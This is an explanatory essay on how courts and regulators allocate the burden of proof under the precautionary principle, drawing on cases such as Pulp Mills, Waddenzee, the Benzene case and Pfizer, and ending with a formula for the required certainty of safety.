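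Regulators have continued to approve other crops. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that they approved a rice with extra iron and zinc in April 2026. MASIPAG, the farmers' network that led the Golden Rice case, called for its immediate suspension, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026). ISAAA, a pro-biotechnology group and a party to the 2015 case, has held workshops for judges. At one in September 2025, organised with the seed company Bayer, participants called for a "risk-based" use of precaution.

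### Do the arguments for reversal hold up?

The most common argument is that the developer has the information. In the mercury case, Benjamin pointed to industrial secrecy and specialised knowledge, and wanted to place the burden on whoever could most easily meet it. The refinery replied that public prosecutors are not a weak party. Benjamin answered that the weakness of the victims matters instead, but this does not fully answer the refinery's objection, because the prosecutors were gathering the evidence. The prosecutors still had a good case for reversing the burden of proof if only the refinery knew what it had released.

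A court could instead order the company to disclose its records. Disclosure is less drastic, and the U.S. Supreme Court relied on this kind of access in *Schaffer*. But a company can only disclose evidence that exists, so one that never tested its waste would have no results to hand over. The argument is also weaker against a public body that has already given its data to a regulator, as with Golden Rice.

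Another argument, found in one of the Brazilian precedents, is that a person who creates or assumes a risk of environmental damage must repair the damage, and so must also prove that their conduct was harmless. This argument works well for mercury, which everyone knows is toxic. It would be circular for the antennas in *Telstra*, because the residents and the company disagreed about whether the antennas posed any risk. Rao's version avoids the circularity by placing the burden on whoever wants to change the status quo, which is usually easy to identify. But it assumes that the status quo is safer, which may be wrong if Bt aubergine would let farmers spray less insecticide.

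Developers also gain from the activity, while other people bear much of the harm. At Vellore, the tanneries made money while nearby farmers lost the use of their land. This is a good reason to make a company pay for safety tests and any damage, but a weaker reason to decide doubtful cases against it, since the public may gain too. Golden Rice, for example, is meant for people short of vitamin A, who lose if a court wrongly stops it.

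The developer can usually study the risk more cheaply as well. A factory can run trials before it builds, with its own materials and staff, while a village would have to pay an outside laboratory to guess at the process. But the developer also wants a particular answer. In *Nayudu*, the company produced reassuring expert evidence and a retired judge with no technical help accepted it, yet public authorities later judged the industry hazardous. Reversing the burden can get a study written, but somebody independent and competent still has to check it. (Whether it improves decisions overall is an empirical matter, for which there is separate evidence.)

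The last argument concerns the consequences of mistakes. Rao held that it is better to err on the side of caution, and quoted the point that a court can decide again when more data is available. If a regulator wrongly refuses a castor oil factory near a reservoir, the company can build elsewhere, but wrongly permitting it may leave two cities without drinking water. The case for reversing the burden is very strong here, but it weakens when delay is harmful. Philippine scientists objected through their national academy, NAST PHL, that the 2024 ruling delayed overdue innovations. Rao also cited an English lawyer's warning that stopping a project may do irreparable damage to an important economic interest. A rule that always reverses the burden does not account for these differences between projects.

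### Can a developer prove a negative?

Opponents of reversing the burden of proof object that nobody can prove something will never cause harm. They are right as a matter of logic, since tests can only show that the risk is below some level. If 300 independent trials under realistic conditions produce no harm, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of harm in one such trial is below about 1%. More trials without harm would lower that figure but never bring it to zero.

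The courts' main answer is to make the developer prove a narrower negative, of a kind that companies routinely prove. Under *Nayudu*, a factory has to remove reasonable concerns, which it can do by showing that its waste stays in sealed drums that do not leak. A Brazilian defendant can show that the mercury came from somewhere else.

Lawyers call a demand for impossible proof *probatio diabolica*, or "devil's proof", and Benjamin feared that the ordinary rule would impose it on victims too. They may have to trace a harm that appears years later through a complicated chain of causes, using facts that the company keeps secret. Since either side may face an impossible task, he preferred to place the burden on the side better equipped to attempt it. This argument is persuasive when the company has records or can run tests, but much less so when the company is accused over a substance that no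 available method can trace.

Some versions of the rule require impossible proof. Mirra, whom Benjamin quoted with approval, would require the defendant to prove "beyond any shadow of doubt" that its activity is not even potentially degrading. Almost any industrial activity is potentially degrading, so a refinery could prove that it did not cause the alleged harm and still fail that test. The Philippine ruling on Golden Rice has the same defect if the agencies must supply the "full scientific certainty" that the Court of Appeals found missing, because no further study of the rice could provide it.

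## Courts that leave the burden on whoever alleges the risk

Many courts accept the precautionary principle but still refuse to make the developer prove safety. They start from the older rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, and depart from it only if a treaty or statute requires it. These courts may still respond to uncertainty by requiring a study of the risk before the project starts, or by letting the challenger win by proving a danger rather than actual harm.

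### The pulp mill on the River Uruguay

The River Uruguay is part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. A 1975 treaty requires each country to prevent pollution of the river and to notify the other, through a joint commission, of any works that might affect it. In 2005 Uruguay gave the Finnish company Botnia initial environmental permission for a pulp mill at Fray Bentos. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) ranks the mill among the largest in the world. Argentina sued in the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, and wanted Uruguay to dismantle the mill.

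In the ICJ's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach and therefore required Uruguay to prove that the mill would not cause significant damage. It also argued that the treaty placed the burden equally on both countries, so that Uruguay had to show the mill was harmless and Argentina had to show it was harmful. An equal burden would not have helped the judges much, because it does not determine who loses when neither side persuades them.

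The judges rejected both arguments in one short paragraph. They wrote that a precautionary approach might help them interpret the treaty, but this did not mean that it "operates as a reversal of the burden of proof". Each country had to prove the facts it asserted, although the judges expected Uruguay to produce any relevant evidence it had.

The judges did not explain why precaution does not shift the burden of proof. Part of the reason may be that they were deciding whether Uruguay had breached the treaty, as Argentina alleged. They held that the treaty did not make them the final authority on whether the mill should go ahead. Uruguay was therefore answering an accusation, whereas a company that applies for a permit is making a request and can more easily be told to justify it.

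Argentina then failed to prove harm from any of the pollutants in dispute. Some of its claims would have failed whoever bore the burden of proof. It blamed the mill for phosphorus, which feeds algae, but did not dispute Uruguay's figures, which showed that the mill contributed about 15 of the roughly 19,000 tonnes entering the river each year, less than 0.1%. Argentina also claimed that oxygen in the water had fallen below the legal minimum, but it had apparently misread a Uruguayan measure of the demand for oxygen. Argentina's own scientists had reported normal oxygen levels.

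Other claims were more closely contested. Argentina's scientists found nonylphenols and reported the highest concentrations in front of the mill and just downstream. Argentina traced the chemicals to industrial detergents, but Uruguay submitted sworn statements from company officials that the mill had never used such detergents. The judges found no clear evidence linking the nonylphenols to the mill. They reached a similar conclusion about an algal bloom in February 2009, which Argentina attributed to the mill and Uruguay attributed to sources upstream or to sewage from a carnival in a nearby Argentine town.

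If Uruguay had borne the burden of proof, the phosphorus claim would probably have had the same outcome, because the mill's share of the phosphorus was so small. The nonylphenol claim might have ended differently, because statements from an operator's own staff are weak evidence of safety, and Uruguay might have needed an independent check of what the mill bought and used.

The judges never said how firmly Argentina had to prove its case. At various points they found that it lacked "clear", "convincing" or "conclusive" evidence, which sounds stricter than the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". *Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood* agrees that Argentina bore the burden but argues that it should only have to meet the ordinary standard, because a higher one would make it nearly impossible for any state to prove an environmental claim. Greenwood still thought Argentina had failed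 to meet the ordinary standard.

Argentina also argued that Uruguay had much better access to the facts. The same argument helped persuade the Brazilian courts to reverse the burden. The ICJ judges replied that Argentina had gathered plenty of data itself and could obtain Uruguay's monitoring reports. This answer works when both sides can sample the same river, but it would not help a claimant who needed to test something inside the mill.

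### Did the judges understand the evidence?

Three judges voted against the finding that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the river. Two of them, Al-Khasawneh and Simma (2010), objected in *Joint dissenting opinion Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* that the ICJ had applied the ordinary burden of proof to claims it could not fully understand without expert help. They did not say that Argentina had proved its case.

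For instance, Argentina had modelled the river in three dimensions, while Botnia's impact assessment used two. The choice affected predictions of how pollution would spread, but the majority saw no need to examine which model was better. Several of the countries' scientists addressed the ICJ as members of the legal teams, so the other side could not question them as witnesses. The majority criticised this practice too.

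Al-Khasawneh and Simma argued that the ICJ should have appointed its own experts or had the parties' experts questioned. The court had the power to do both, and in the 1940s it had used naval experts in a case about mines off the Albanian coast.

Their criticism matters because a judge may be undecided for two reasons. The science may be unsettled, which is what the burden of proof is meant for, or it may be reasonably clear to specialists but the judge cannot follow it. In the second case, the burden of proof decides a question that an expert could have answered. Reversing the burden would not solve this problem, since the developer would then lose because the judge did not understand its evidence.

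### The duty to assess impacts

The ICJ did impose a duty on Uruguay that has some of the effect of a reversed burden. It held that states must carry out an environmental impact assessment when a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. The court reasoned that so many states had accepted this practice that general international law might now require it. The state must finish the assessment before the project starts and then monitor the effects, if necessary for as long as the project lasts.

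This duty forces the country that wants the project to produce evidence, which partly answers the worry that developers have no reason to study their own risks. But the country does not have to prove safety, and it decides what its assessment contains, subject to a duty of due diligence, meaning reasonable care in making and enforcing rules. Argentina objected that Uruguay had not properly considered other sites or consulted the people affected. The judges rejected both complaints, noting that Botnia had evaluated four sites and that residents had submitted 138 documents at or around a public hearing.

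Uruguay did break the treaty's procedural rules. It issued environmental permits before giving the joint commission and Argentina the information they were due, and it authorised construction work before the negotiation period had ended. But the only remedy was the ICJ's finding of a breach. The treaty gave Argentina no veto, so Uruguay could have built the mill after the negotiations failed, and the ICJ refused to order its removal. Greenwood considered the procedural breach narrower than the majority did, because he thought preparatory work such as clearing land or laying foundations was compatible with negotiating in good faith.

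A duty to assess therefore gives objectors information and time if the developer obeys it. If the developer ignores it and no harm is found, the project may survive. A legislature that wanted a stronger duty could provide that a permit is invalid without an adequate assessment.

*Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* criticised his colleagues for not dwelling on the principles of prevention and precaution, even though both countries had invoked general principles of law.

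### Judges who would have gone further

Ireland had tried to reverse the burden nine years earlier, in a dispute over a British nuclear plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. The plant would turn spent nuclear fuel into a new fuel called mixed oxide, or MOX, according to the *Order in the MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* (2001) of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Ireland had started a case before a panel of arbitrators, but the plant was due to open around 20 December 2001, before the panel would be in place. Ireland therefore asked ITLOS for an emergency order suspending the plant's authorisation.

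Ireland argued that precaution required the United Kingdom to show that no harm would arise, and that this should affect how the tribunal judged urgency. The United Kingdom replied that the risk of pollution was "infinitesimally small" and that Ireland had supplied no proof of serious harm. On 3 December the tribunal refused to suspend the plant, because it did not consider the situation urgent enough in the short time before the arbitrators took over. It did not rule on the burden of proof. Instead, it ordered the two countries to exchange information, monitor the risks, devise measures to prevent pollution, and report back by 17 December.

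*Separate Opinion of Judge Wolfrum* accepted more of Ireland's theory than the tribunal did, but Wolfrum still voted against suspending the plant. He thought reversing the burden of proof was the one agreed consequence of the precautionary principle, though he doubted whether the principle was yet binding on all states. He overstated the agreement even then, because many courts and scholars read the principle more narrowly.

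His reason for refusing Ireland is more convincing. If a plausible allegation of serious risk reversed the burden at the emergency stage, any claimant who made one would automatically get a suspension before anybody had examined the evidence. An emergency order also should not decide the main case in advance.

*Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Székely* argues that the tribunal should have given the benefit of the doubt to Ireland, which had appointed Székely for the case. He called the plant's 1993 environmental statement "surprisingly empty and superficial" and objected that it contained only the proponent's assertions that there would be no impact. He thought the tribunal had no scientific basis for believing those assertions and should have suspended the plant given the uncertainty.

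Székely identified a real weakness, because the tribunal did not examine the quality of the British evidence, although it never expressly accepted that evidence either. It could have made the suspension depend on the quality of the assessment, a more limited step than requiring proof of no harm. No court later settled the matter. In 2006 the European Court of Justice held that Ireland should not have taken the dispute outside the European Union's legal system, and Ireland withdrew its claim the next year.

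The fullest argument by ICJ judges for reversing the burden of proof is in the dissents in the 1995 *Nuclear Tests* case. France had announced a final series of underground tests in the South Pacific, and New Zealand asked the ICJ to reopen a case from the 1970s. New Zealand argued that France had to show beforehand that the tests would not release radioactive material into the sea. The ICJ dismissed the request by twelve votes to three because the original case concerned tests in the atmosphere, so it never ruled on the burden of proof.

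Judge Christopher Weeramantry would have let the case proceed. He noted that the evidence about an environmental danger may be largely in the hands of the party causing it, and saw the precautionary principle as the law's answer to this problem. New Zealand could not realistically drill into a French atoll to find out whether the rock would hold. Weeramantry still required more than a bare allegation, but he found that New Zealand had made out a preliminary case, which France then needed to answer.

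Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand whom his country had appointed as a judge for the case, also dissented. He would have weighed the probability of harm against the usefulness of the activity and the measures needed to remove the risk. Both dissents are closer to *Telstra* than to a rule that the developer must prove safety from the start. Both judges were outvoted, and fifteen years later, in *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ refused to reverse the burden of proof and did not adopt Weeramantry's reasoning.

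### When the government is the one taking precautions

The rule that a claimant must prove its case can also favour a government that bans a risky activity, as it did in *EC-Hormones* (1998). The European Communities had banned the sale of meat from cattle treated with certain growth hormones. The United States and Canada, which exported such meat, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO agreement on food safety lets countries set their own level of protection but requires them to base their measures on a risk assessment.

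The WTO panel that first heard the dispute put the burden on the Europeans. The agreement presumes that measures conforming to international food standards are lawful, and the panel inferred that a country with stricter rules must justify them. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, rejected that inference because the agreement made choosing a higher level of protection a right, not an exception that a country had to justify. The exporters therefore had to make a preliminary case that the ban broke a particular provision before the Europeans had to rebut it.

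Even after this correction, the Appellate Body ruled against the ban. It found that the European studies dealt with the cancer risks of hormones in general, not with the residues that remain in meat. One scientist had estimated that one in every million women would develop breast cancer from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogen as directed. The Appellate Body gave the estimate little weight because it did not come from the scientist's own research on residues in meat.

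It said that a government may act on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists, and that governments often act cautiously where lives are at stake. But the precautionary principle could not override the express duty to base a ban on a risk assessment. A country that takes precautions under this agreement therefore starts without the burden of proof, but will probably lose if it has not studied the specific risk. Where the evidence is insufficient for a proper assessment, the agreement allows provisional measures while the country looks for more evidence.

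WTO panels can also consult independent experts on the science. Al-Khasawneh and Simma described the panels' use of such experts, in this dispute and others, as a model for the ICJ.

### American courts and the danger of harm

In the United States, the leading cases of the 1970s and 1980s put the burden of proof on the government. They were mainly about what the government had to prove.

The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and discharged about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior. The waste contained fibres that resembled asbestos, which were also found in the drinking water of Duluth and other towns. Inhaled asbestos causes cancer, but nobody knew whether swallowing it does. A study of tissue from deceased long-term Duluth residents did not find a build-up of the fibres.

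The trial judge ordered the plant to stop at once in April 1974, and an appeals court quickly suspended the order. In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the full appeals court concluded that the government had not shown that harm was more likely than not. That would have ended an ordinary damages claim, but the federal water pollution statute covered discharges "endangering" people's health, and the court read this to include potential harm. The evidence supported "a reasonable medical concern", much the same threshold as the Supreme Court of India later adopted in *Nayudu*. But the government had to establish that concern in Minnesota, whereas in India the company has to remove it.

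The court also relied on the uncertainty when it chose the remedy. Because the danger was not imminent and the plant employed more than 3,000 people, the court gave Reserve a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land. If Minnesota finally refused permission for a site, the company would have one more year to end the discharge. The court wanted prompt action on the plant's air emissions, where the evidence of danger was stronger.

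Reserve stopped discharging into the lake in 1980, five years after the ruling. The gradual order left Duluth exposed to new waste that might have been harmful, though the authorities could filter its water. It also avoided closing the plant over fibres that might have been harmless. The decision shows that a court can find a risk serious enough to end an activity without ordering an immediate stop.

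In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a maker of lead additives challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulation that required refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The EPA had issued it under a provision for fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. Ethyl argued that the EPA needed proof of actual harm from lead in car exhaust. Such proof was hard to get because people also absorb lead from food, paint and dust.

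A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the regulation by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that a danger exists before the harm occurs, and that its seriousness depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be. A small chance of a terrible outcome can therefore count as a danger, as can a larger chance of a milder one. Where the science was unsettled and the statute was precautionary, the EPA could draw conclusions from "suspected, but not completely substantiated, relationships between facts", but it still had to explain how it reasoned from the evidence.

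Wright's approach made the government's task easier. The EPA had to show danger rather than actual injury, and the judges reviewed whether its conclusion was rational instead of deciding the science themselves. The narrow vote suggests how contested this approach was, but Congress endorsed it in 1977 by amending the statute to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

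### Benzene and the size of the risk

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court required more evidence from a different agency. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had little direct evidence about exposures as low as 10 parts per million, so it relied on a general policy that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless somebody proves otherwise. In effect, this policy made industry prove that a safe level existed.

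The Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the *Benzene* case, but no opinion had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote for the plurality, held that OSHA first had to show that the existing limit more likely than not left workers exposed to a significant risk. He cited the general rule that the proponent of an order bears the burden of proof, which the Court later interpreted in *Greenwich Collieries*. He noted that Congress had sometimes made manufacturers prove that a substance was safe, but had not done so in this statute.

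Stevens illustrated what "significant" means with two examples. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. A reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens did not say where between them a risk becomes significant. OSHA later treated one in a thousand over a working life as a benchmark.

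As with a threat under *Telstra*, OSHA had to prove the risk rather than the harm. Suppose the evidence indicates a 60% chance that the risk of death is above one in a thousand and a 40% chance that it is negligible. The agency can then meet the test, although any one worker will almost certainly be unharmed. If the percentages are reversed, the agency fails, even though a 40% chance of a serious workplace hazard would worry most people.

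Stevens softened the requirement by allowing OSHA to use cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them, and to risk erring on the side of too much protection. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the decision made workers bear the consequences of medical uncertainty. His objection has some force, given what followed. OSHA took until 1987 to reissue the limit of 1 part per million, with a numerical risk assessment. It estimated that 45 years of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers, far above the one in a thousand in Stevens's example.

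Many workplaces were already well below the old limit, so the delay did not expose most workers to a risk of that size. But the law allowed that risk for nine more years while OSHA assembled its case. Still, the burden of proof led the agency to write the risk assessment, and its earlier policy could have justified strict limits on carcinogens that posed almost no danger at low doses.

OSHA could calculate the risk because scientists had tracked deaths among workers who had breathed large amounts of benzene. An agency that must prove a significant risk from a new technology has no such records. This is a problem for any bill that makes the government prove an AI risk before it can act.

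### What changed in 2025

Three international rulings in 2025 strengthened the position of people who allege environmental harm, but none made it a general rule that the defendant must prove safety.

In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, decided in January, the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had violated the right to life by failing to respond diligently enough to decades of illegal dumping, burying and burning of waste in Campania. Organised crime was often responsible, and about 2.9 million people live in the affected area. The court found it was enough that residents faced a sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable risk to life. They did not have to prove that a particular pollutant had caused a particular illness, and scientific uncertainty about the exact health effects did not excuse the state from protecting them.

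*Cannavacciuolo* lightened the claimants' burden of proof but did not reverse it. The residents still had to show a real risk, and parliamentary inquiries and health studies had supplied ample evidence. Once they had shown it, the judges closely examined what Italy had done and when. They gave Italy two years to adopt a full strategy for the area, with independent monitoring and a public source of information. As in *Reserve Mining*, the court accepted proof of danger as enough and allowed time to act.

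In July 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published OC-32/25, an advisory opinion on the climate emergency requested by Chile and Colombia. The court said that human rights law requires enhanced due diligence from states, which includes regulating and supervising companies and acting on the best available science. It also called for flexible rules of evidence to help victims who have less access to information or cannot easily trace the cause of their harm. National courts could use this to shift the burden of proof in particular cases, but the opinion does not require them to do so in every climate case.

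The ICJ gave its own advisory opinion on climate change later that month. It held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and called this standard stringent because the threat is so grave. Precaution helps determine what due diligence requires, so a state cannot wait for full certainty before acting. The opinion mainly tightened the duty of care and did not reverse the burden of proof.

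The ICJ kept its existing causation test for compensation, which requires a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and the damage, but said courts can apply it flexibly. A claimant has to connect an event such as a drought to climate change, and then connect the damage to a particular state or group of states. The involvement of many polluters does not make this impossible. Scientific methods for attributing weather events to climate change may help with the first step, but they do not by themselves show how much of the loss one state must pay for.

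Völkerrechtsblog's *On the science coloured glasses of the ICJ* contrasts the use of science in the climate advisory opinion with *Pulp Mills*, where the majority seemed to treat scientific evidence as a nuisance. The contrast is fair, but the evidence was also much easier to use in the advisory opinion. The states before the ICJ broadly accepted the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science, and the judges did not have to decide whether one state had caused a particular loss. In *Pulp Mills*, they had two sets of experts who disagreed about the same stretch of river. A claimant in a field without agreed science would still face much the same difficulty as Argentina did.

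## How sure a decision-maker must be that an activity is safe

European Union law sets one of the strictest standards of proof for developers. The Habitats Directive of 1992 protects a network of wildlife sites across the member states. If a project might harm one of these sites, the authorities must normally refuse it unless no reasonable scientific doubt remains that the site will be safe. The South Australian court that heard the tuna farm case required proof only on the balance of probabilities. Both rules put the burden on the developer, but a developer whose evidence is good but incomplete could pass the Australian test and fail the European one.

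### Cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea

The European standard comes from the European Court of Justice's 2004 judgment in *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging*, known as *Waddenzee* after the Dutch name for the Wadden Sea. Boats had mechanically harvested cockles there for many years under annual licences from the Dutch government. Two conservation groups challenged the licences for 1999 and 2000, arguing that the fishing permanently damaged the seabed and reduced the numbers of oystercatchers and eider ducks by taking their food.

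The Dutch government had already taken some precautions. It had permanently closed certain areas to cockle fishing. In years when food was scarce, it reserved enough cockles and mussels to meet 60% of the birds' average needs, reasoning that they could also eat clams and shore crabs. Its policy gave conservation the benefit of the doubt only where the best information left "obvious doubt" about the safety of the ecosystem, and most of the available studies did not clearly show significant harm.

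The Dutch Council of State, which heard the challenge, asked the European judges what the directive required. The directive sets up two decisions. An authority must assess any project "likely to have a significant effect" on a protected site. It may then approve the project only after ascertaining that the project will not harm the site's integrity.

The judges set a very low threshold for requiring an assessment. Despite the word "likely", the authority must assess the activity unless it can exclude a significant effect "on the basis of objective information". An effect is significant if it is likely to undermine the site's conservation objectives, so a brief disturbance that did not threaten them would not count. Cockle fishing was not exempt just because it had gone on for many years. Each annual licence involved a fresh decision about whether and where to fish, so each one could be a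 new project.

The Council of State had asked whether an authority could approve a project when there was no obvious doubt about its safety, or only when there was no doubt at all. The judges chose a test between the two, though much closer to the second. The authority must refuse approval unless it is convinced that the project will not harm the site's integrity, and it can be convinced only where "no reasonable scientific doubt remains".

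Studies that find no clear harm do not show that harm is absent. Such inconclusive research helped the fishing industry under the Dutch policy because it raised no obvious doubt about safety, but under the European test the same research counts against the industry until someone resolves the question.

The judges justified the strict test by saying that a less stringent one could not protect sites as effectively. That argument is weak on its own, since it would support any degree of strictness, including a ban on all fishing. A better justification is that the directive does not make refusal final. A government may still approve a project that fails the test if there is no alternative, if it takes measures to compensate for the damage, and if there are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", which can be social or economic. A government therefore considers a project's benefits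 only after the project has failed the safety test, whereas the tribunal in *Telstra* would weigh the assumed damage against the benefits in a single decision.

Dutch judges soon applied the same approach to companies that wanted to introduce Irish mussels and oysters into the Oosterschelde, another protected area. According to a case summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2006), the minister should not have issued a licence because nobody had shown that there would be no significant effects.

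### Gaps in an assessment

Nine years after *Waddenzee*, the European Court of Justice's *Peter Sweetman and Others v An Bord Pleanála* (2013) addressed what an assessment has to contain. The Irish planning board had approved a bypass around Galway that would cross a protected site at Lough Corrib and permanently destroy about 1.47 hectares of limestone pavement, a rare habitat. This was about half of one percent of the site's 270 hectares of limestone pavement. The board accepted that the road would have a "localised severe impact" but concluded that it would not harm the site's integrity.

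The judges disagreed. Ireland had protected the site partly for its irreplaceable limestone pavement, so the lasting loss of even part of that habitat would harm the site's integrity. The judges added that an assessment may not have gaps and must contain "complete, precise and definitive findings" capable of removing all reasonable scientific doubt.

Everyone in *Sweetman* accepted that the road would destroy some limestone pavement, but they disagreed over whether losing a small part of it counted as harm. If the judges had accepted the board's view that it did not, the road could have passed even the strictest standard of certainty, because everyone could have been certain that most of the pavement would survive. A legislature that wants a demanding safety test therefore has to define the harm as carefully as the standard of proof.

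A lack of definitive findings has been enough to stop projects. In 2018 the Irish Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of planning permission for a wind farm in County Clare. According to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*, Chief Justice Frank Clarke treated the planning board as having the power to grant permission in such cases only if it had made complete, precise and definitive findings. The ruling concerned the board's missing findings and did not establish that the turbines would harm anything. Wind farms also have environmental benefits, so a strict standard can delay one kind of environmental protection for the sake of another.

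The United Kingdom kept the European test after leaving the EU. In October 2025, in *C G Fry & Son v Secretary of State*, the UK Supreme Court held that the duty to assess can apply even when a builder already has planning permission and is only asking the council to approve the remaining conditions. But the Planning and Infrastructure Act, which became law two months later, allows some developers to pay a levy towards a wider conservation plan instead of showing that their own project will not harm a site. The plan's measures must outweigh the damage overall, which is a looser test than having no reasonable doubt about harm.

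### Real risks and hypothetical ones

The EU's courts had rejected the demand for zero risk two years before *Waddenzee* set the test of "no reasonable scientific doubt", which can sound like such a demand. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed in low doses to promote growth. Many scientists feared that bacteria would become resistant in animals and spread to people, and that these drugs and related ones would then stop working in people. Nobody had proved that this happened with the four antibiotics.

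Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin. It sued in the Court of First Instance, then the lower of the EU's main courts, arguing that the Council had pursued an unrealistic "zero risk" policy for political reasons. In 1999 the court's president refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, because the consequences for public health would be very serious if resistance increased, according to a European Court of Justice press release.

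Pfizer lost its main case in 2002. According to the court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), a regulator may act before anyone has established how real or serious a danger is, but it may not rely on "mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified. It also may not set the acceptable risk at zero.

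The evidence against virginiamycin was disputed. Denmark had submitted a laboratory report warning that resistance could spread from animals to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition replied that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and that a full assessment would need figures on how much resistance came from livestock. Denmark then produced a study on live rats as further evidence of such transfer. The committee said the study added nothing new, but the Council still imposed the ban.

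The judges held that the Council could depart from its scientists' advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. Segnana (2002), a case note on the ruling, agrees with the judges that deciding how much risk society should accept is a political task, because scientific advisers have no democratic mandate. The judges also took into account that resistance is "virtually irreversible". But they checked only for a manifest error, so they could uphold the ban without agreeing that the evidence justified it.

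*Pfizer* is about when a regulator may restrict a product, and *Waddenzee* is about when an authority must refuse a project. Suppose good evidence puts the chance of lasting damage at 2%. That risk is more than conjecture, so under *Pfizer* a regulator could ban the product or decide that society should accept the risk. If a project posed the same risk to the integrity of a protected site, the authority would probably have to refuse it under *Waddenzee*, because scientists would have a well-founded reason to think the damage could occur.

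English judges have also asked what an objector must show before an authority has to investigate. In the Court of Appeal case *Boggis and anor v Natural England* (2009), residents of Easton Bavents, on the Suffolk coast, had built a bank without planning permission to slow the erosion of the cliffs near their homes. It was made of soil and other soft material and was about a kilometre long. In 2006 the conservation agency English Nature confirmed the cliffs as a protected geological site, and the residents feared that this would stop them from maintaining the bank. They argued, among other things, that leaving the cliffs to erode might damage a protected bird area further north, a risk English Nature had not assessed.

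Lord Justice Sullivan held that the Habitats Directive's duty to assess did not apply, because protecting a site is not a "plan or project". He considered the evidence anyway. Nobody had mentioned a risk to the bird area before the decision. Afterwards, the residents' expert, an oceanographer, wrote that the risk of significant physical effects on a beach there by 2050 "cannot be discounted", but he said he had no expertise in nature conservation. Sullivan accepted that a risk is enough to require an assessment, even if the harm is not probable. But someone who objects after an approval must produce "credible evidence that there was a real, rather than a hypothetical, risk".

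These remarks were not strictly necessary to the decision, because the residents had already lost on the other point. They are still sensible for dangers that nobody had thought of. An authority cannot have excluded a risk it never considered, so without Sullivan's requirement an objector could overturn almost any approval by inventing a new risk later. The requirement is harder to defend where the developer knew about a danger and did not disclose it, or where only an assessment could have produced the evidence.

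Tests based on likelihood can also miss dangers that are improbable but very large. In 2013 a British minister approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station without consulting Ireland. The minister had considered a severe accident very unlikely. An Taisce, Ireland's national trust, argued that the minister had misunderstood the phrase "likely significant environmental effects" in the EU directive on environmental impact assessment. An Taisce lost in two courts, and the UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal, according to Estates Gazette's *End of the road for Irish National Trust's trans-border challenge*. A decision-maker has to consider how bad a disaster would be when deciding whether a small chance of it is acceptable.

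### Deriving a standard from the cost of mistakes

A simple formula gives how sure a decision-maker must be that an activity is safe. Let *p* be the probability that the activity is harmful, *H* the loss from wrongly permitting it, and *B* the loss from wrongly refusing it, which is mainly the benefit people miss when a harmless activity does not go ahead.

A decision-maker who permits the activity makes a mistake if it turns out to be harmful, so the expected cost of permitting is *pH*. A decision-maker who refuses makes a mistake if the activity would have been harmless, so the expected cost of refusing is (1 − *p*)*B*. Permitting has the lower expected cost when

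*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*

Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) < *B*. The decision-maker should therefore permit the activity only when

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *H* equals *B* and the ceiling is 1/2, which matches the ordinary civil standard. If wrongly permitting the activity is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, *H* equals 99*B* and the ceiling is *B*/(100*B*), or 1%. The applicant then has to make the decision-maker more than 99% sure that the activity is safe.

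The formula also shows how much worse one mistake must be than the other to justify a given standard. Requiring 80% confidence in safety makes sense if wrongly permitting the activity is four times as bad as wrongly refusing it. Requiring 95% confidence implies that it is 19 times as bad. We can ask anyone who proposes a strict standard whether they accept the ratio it implies.

In the earlier example, the factory's discharge was worth 30 units, and a fish kill would do 100 units of damage. If the factory brings its benefit whether or not the fish die, *B* is 30 and *H*, the damage minus the benefit, is 70. The ceiling is 30/100, or 30%. A 10% chance of a fish kill is below that, so the factory should get its permit. Assuming that the fish will die, as under *Telstra*, would put *p* far above the ceiling.

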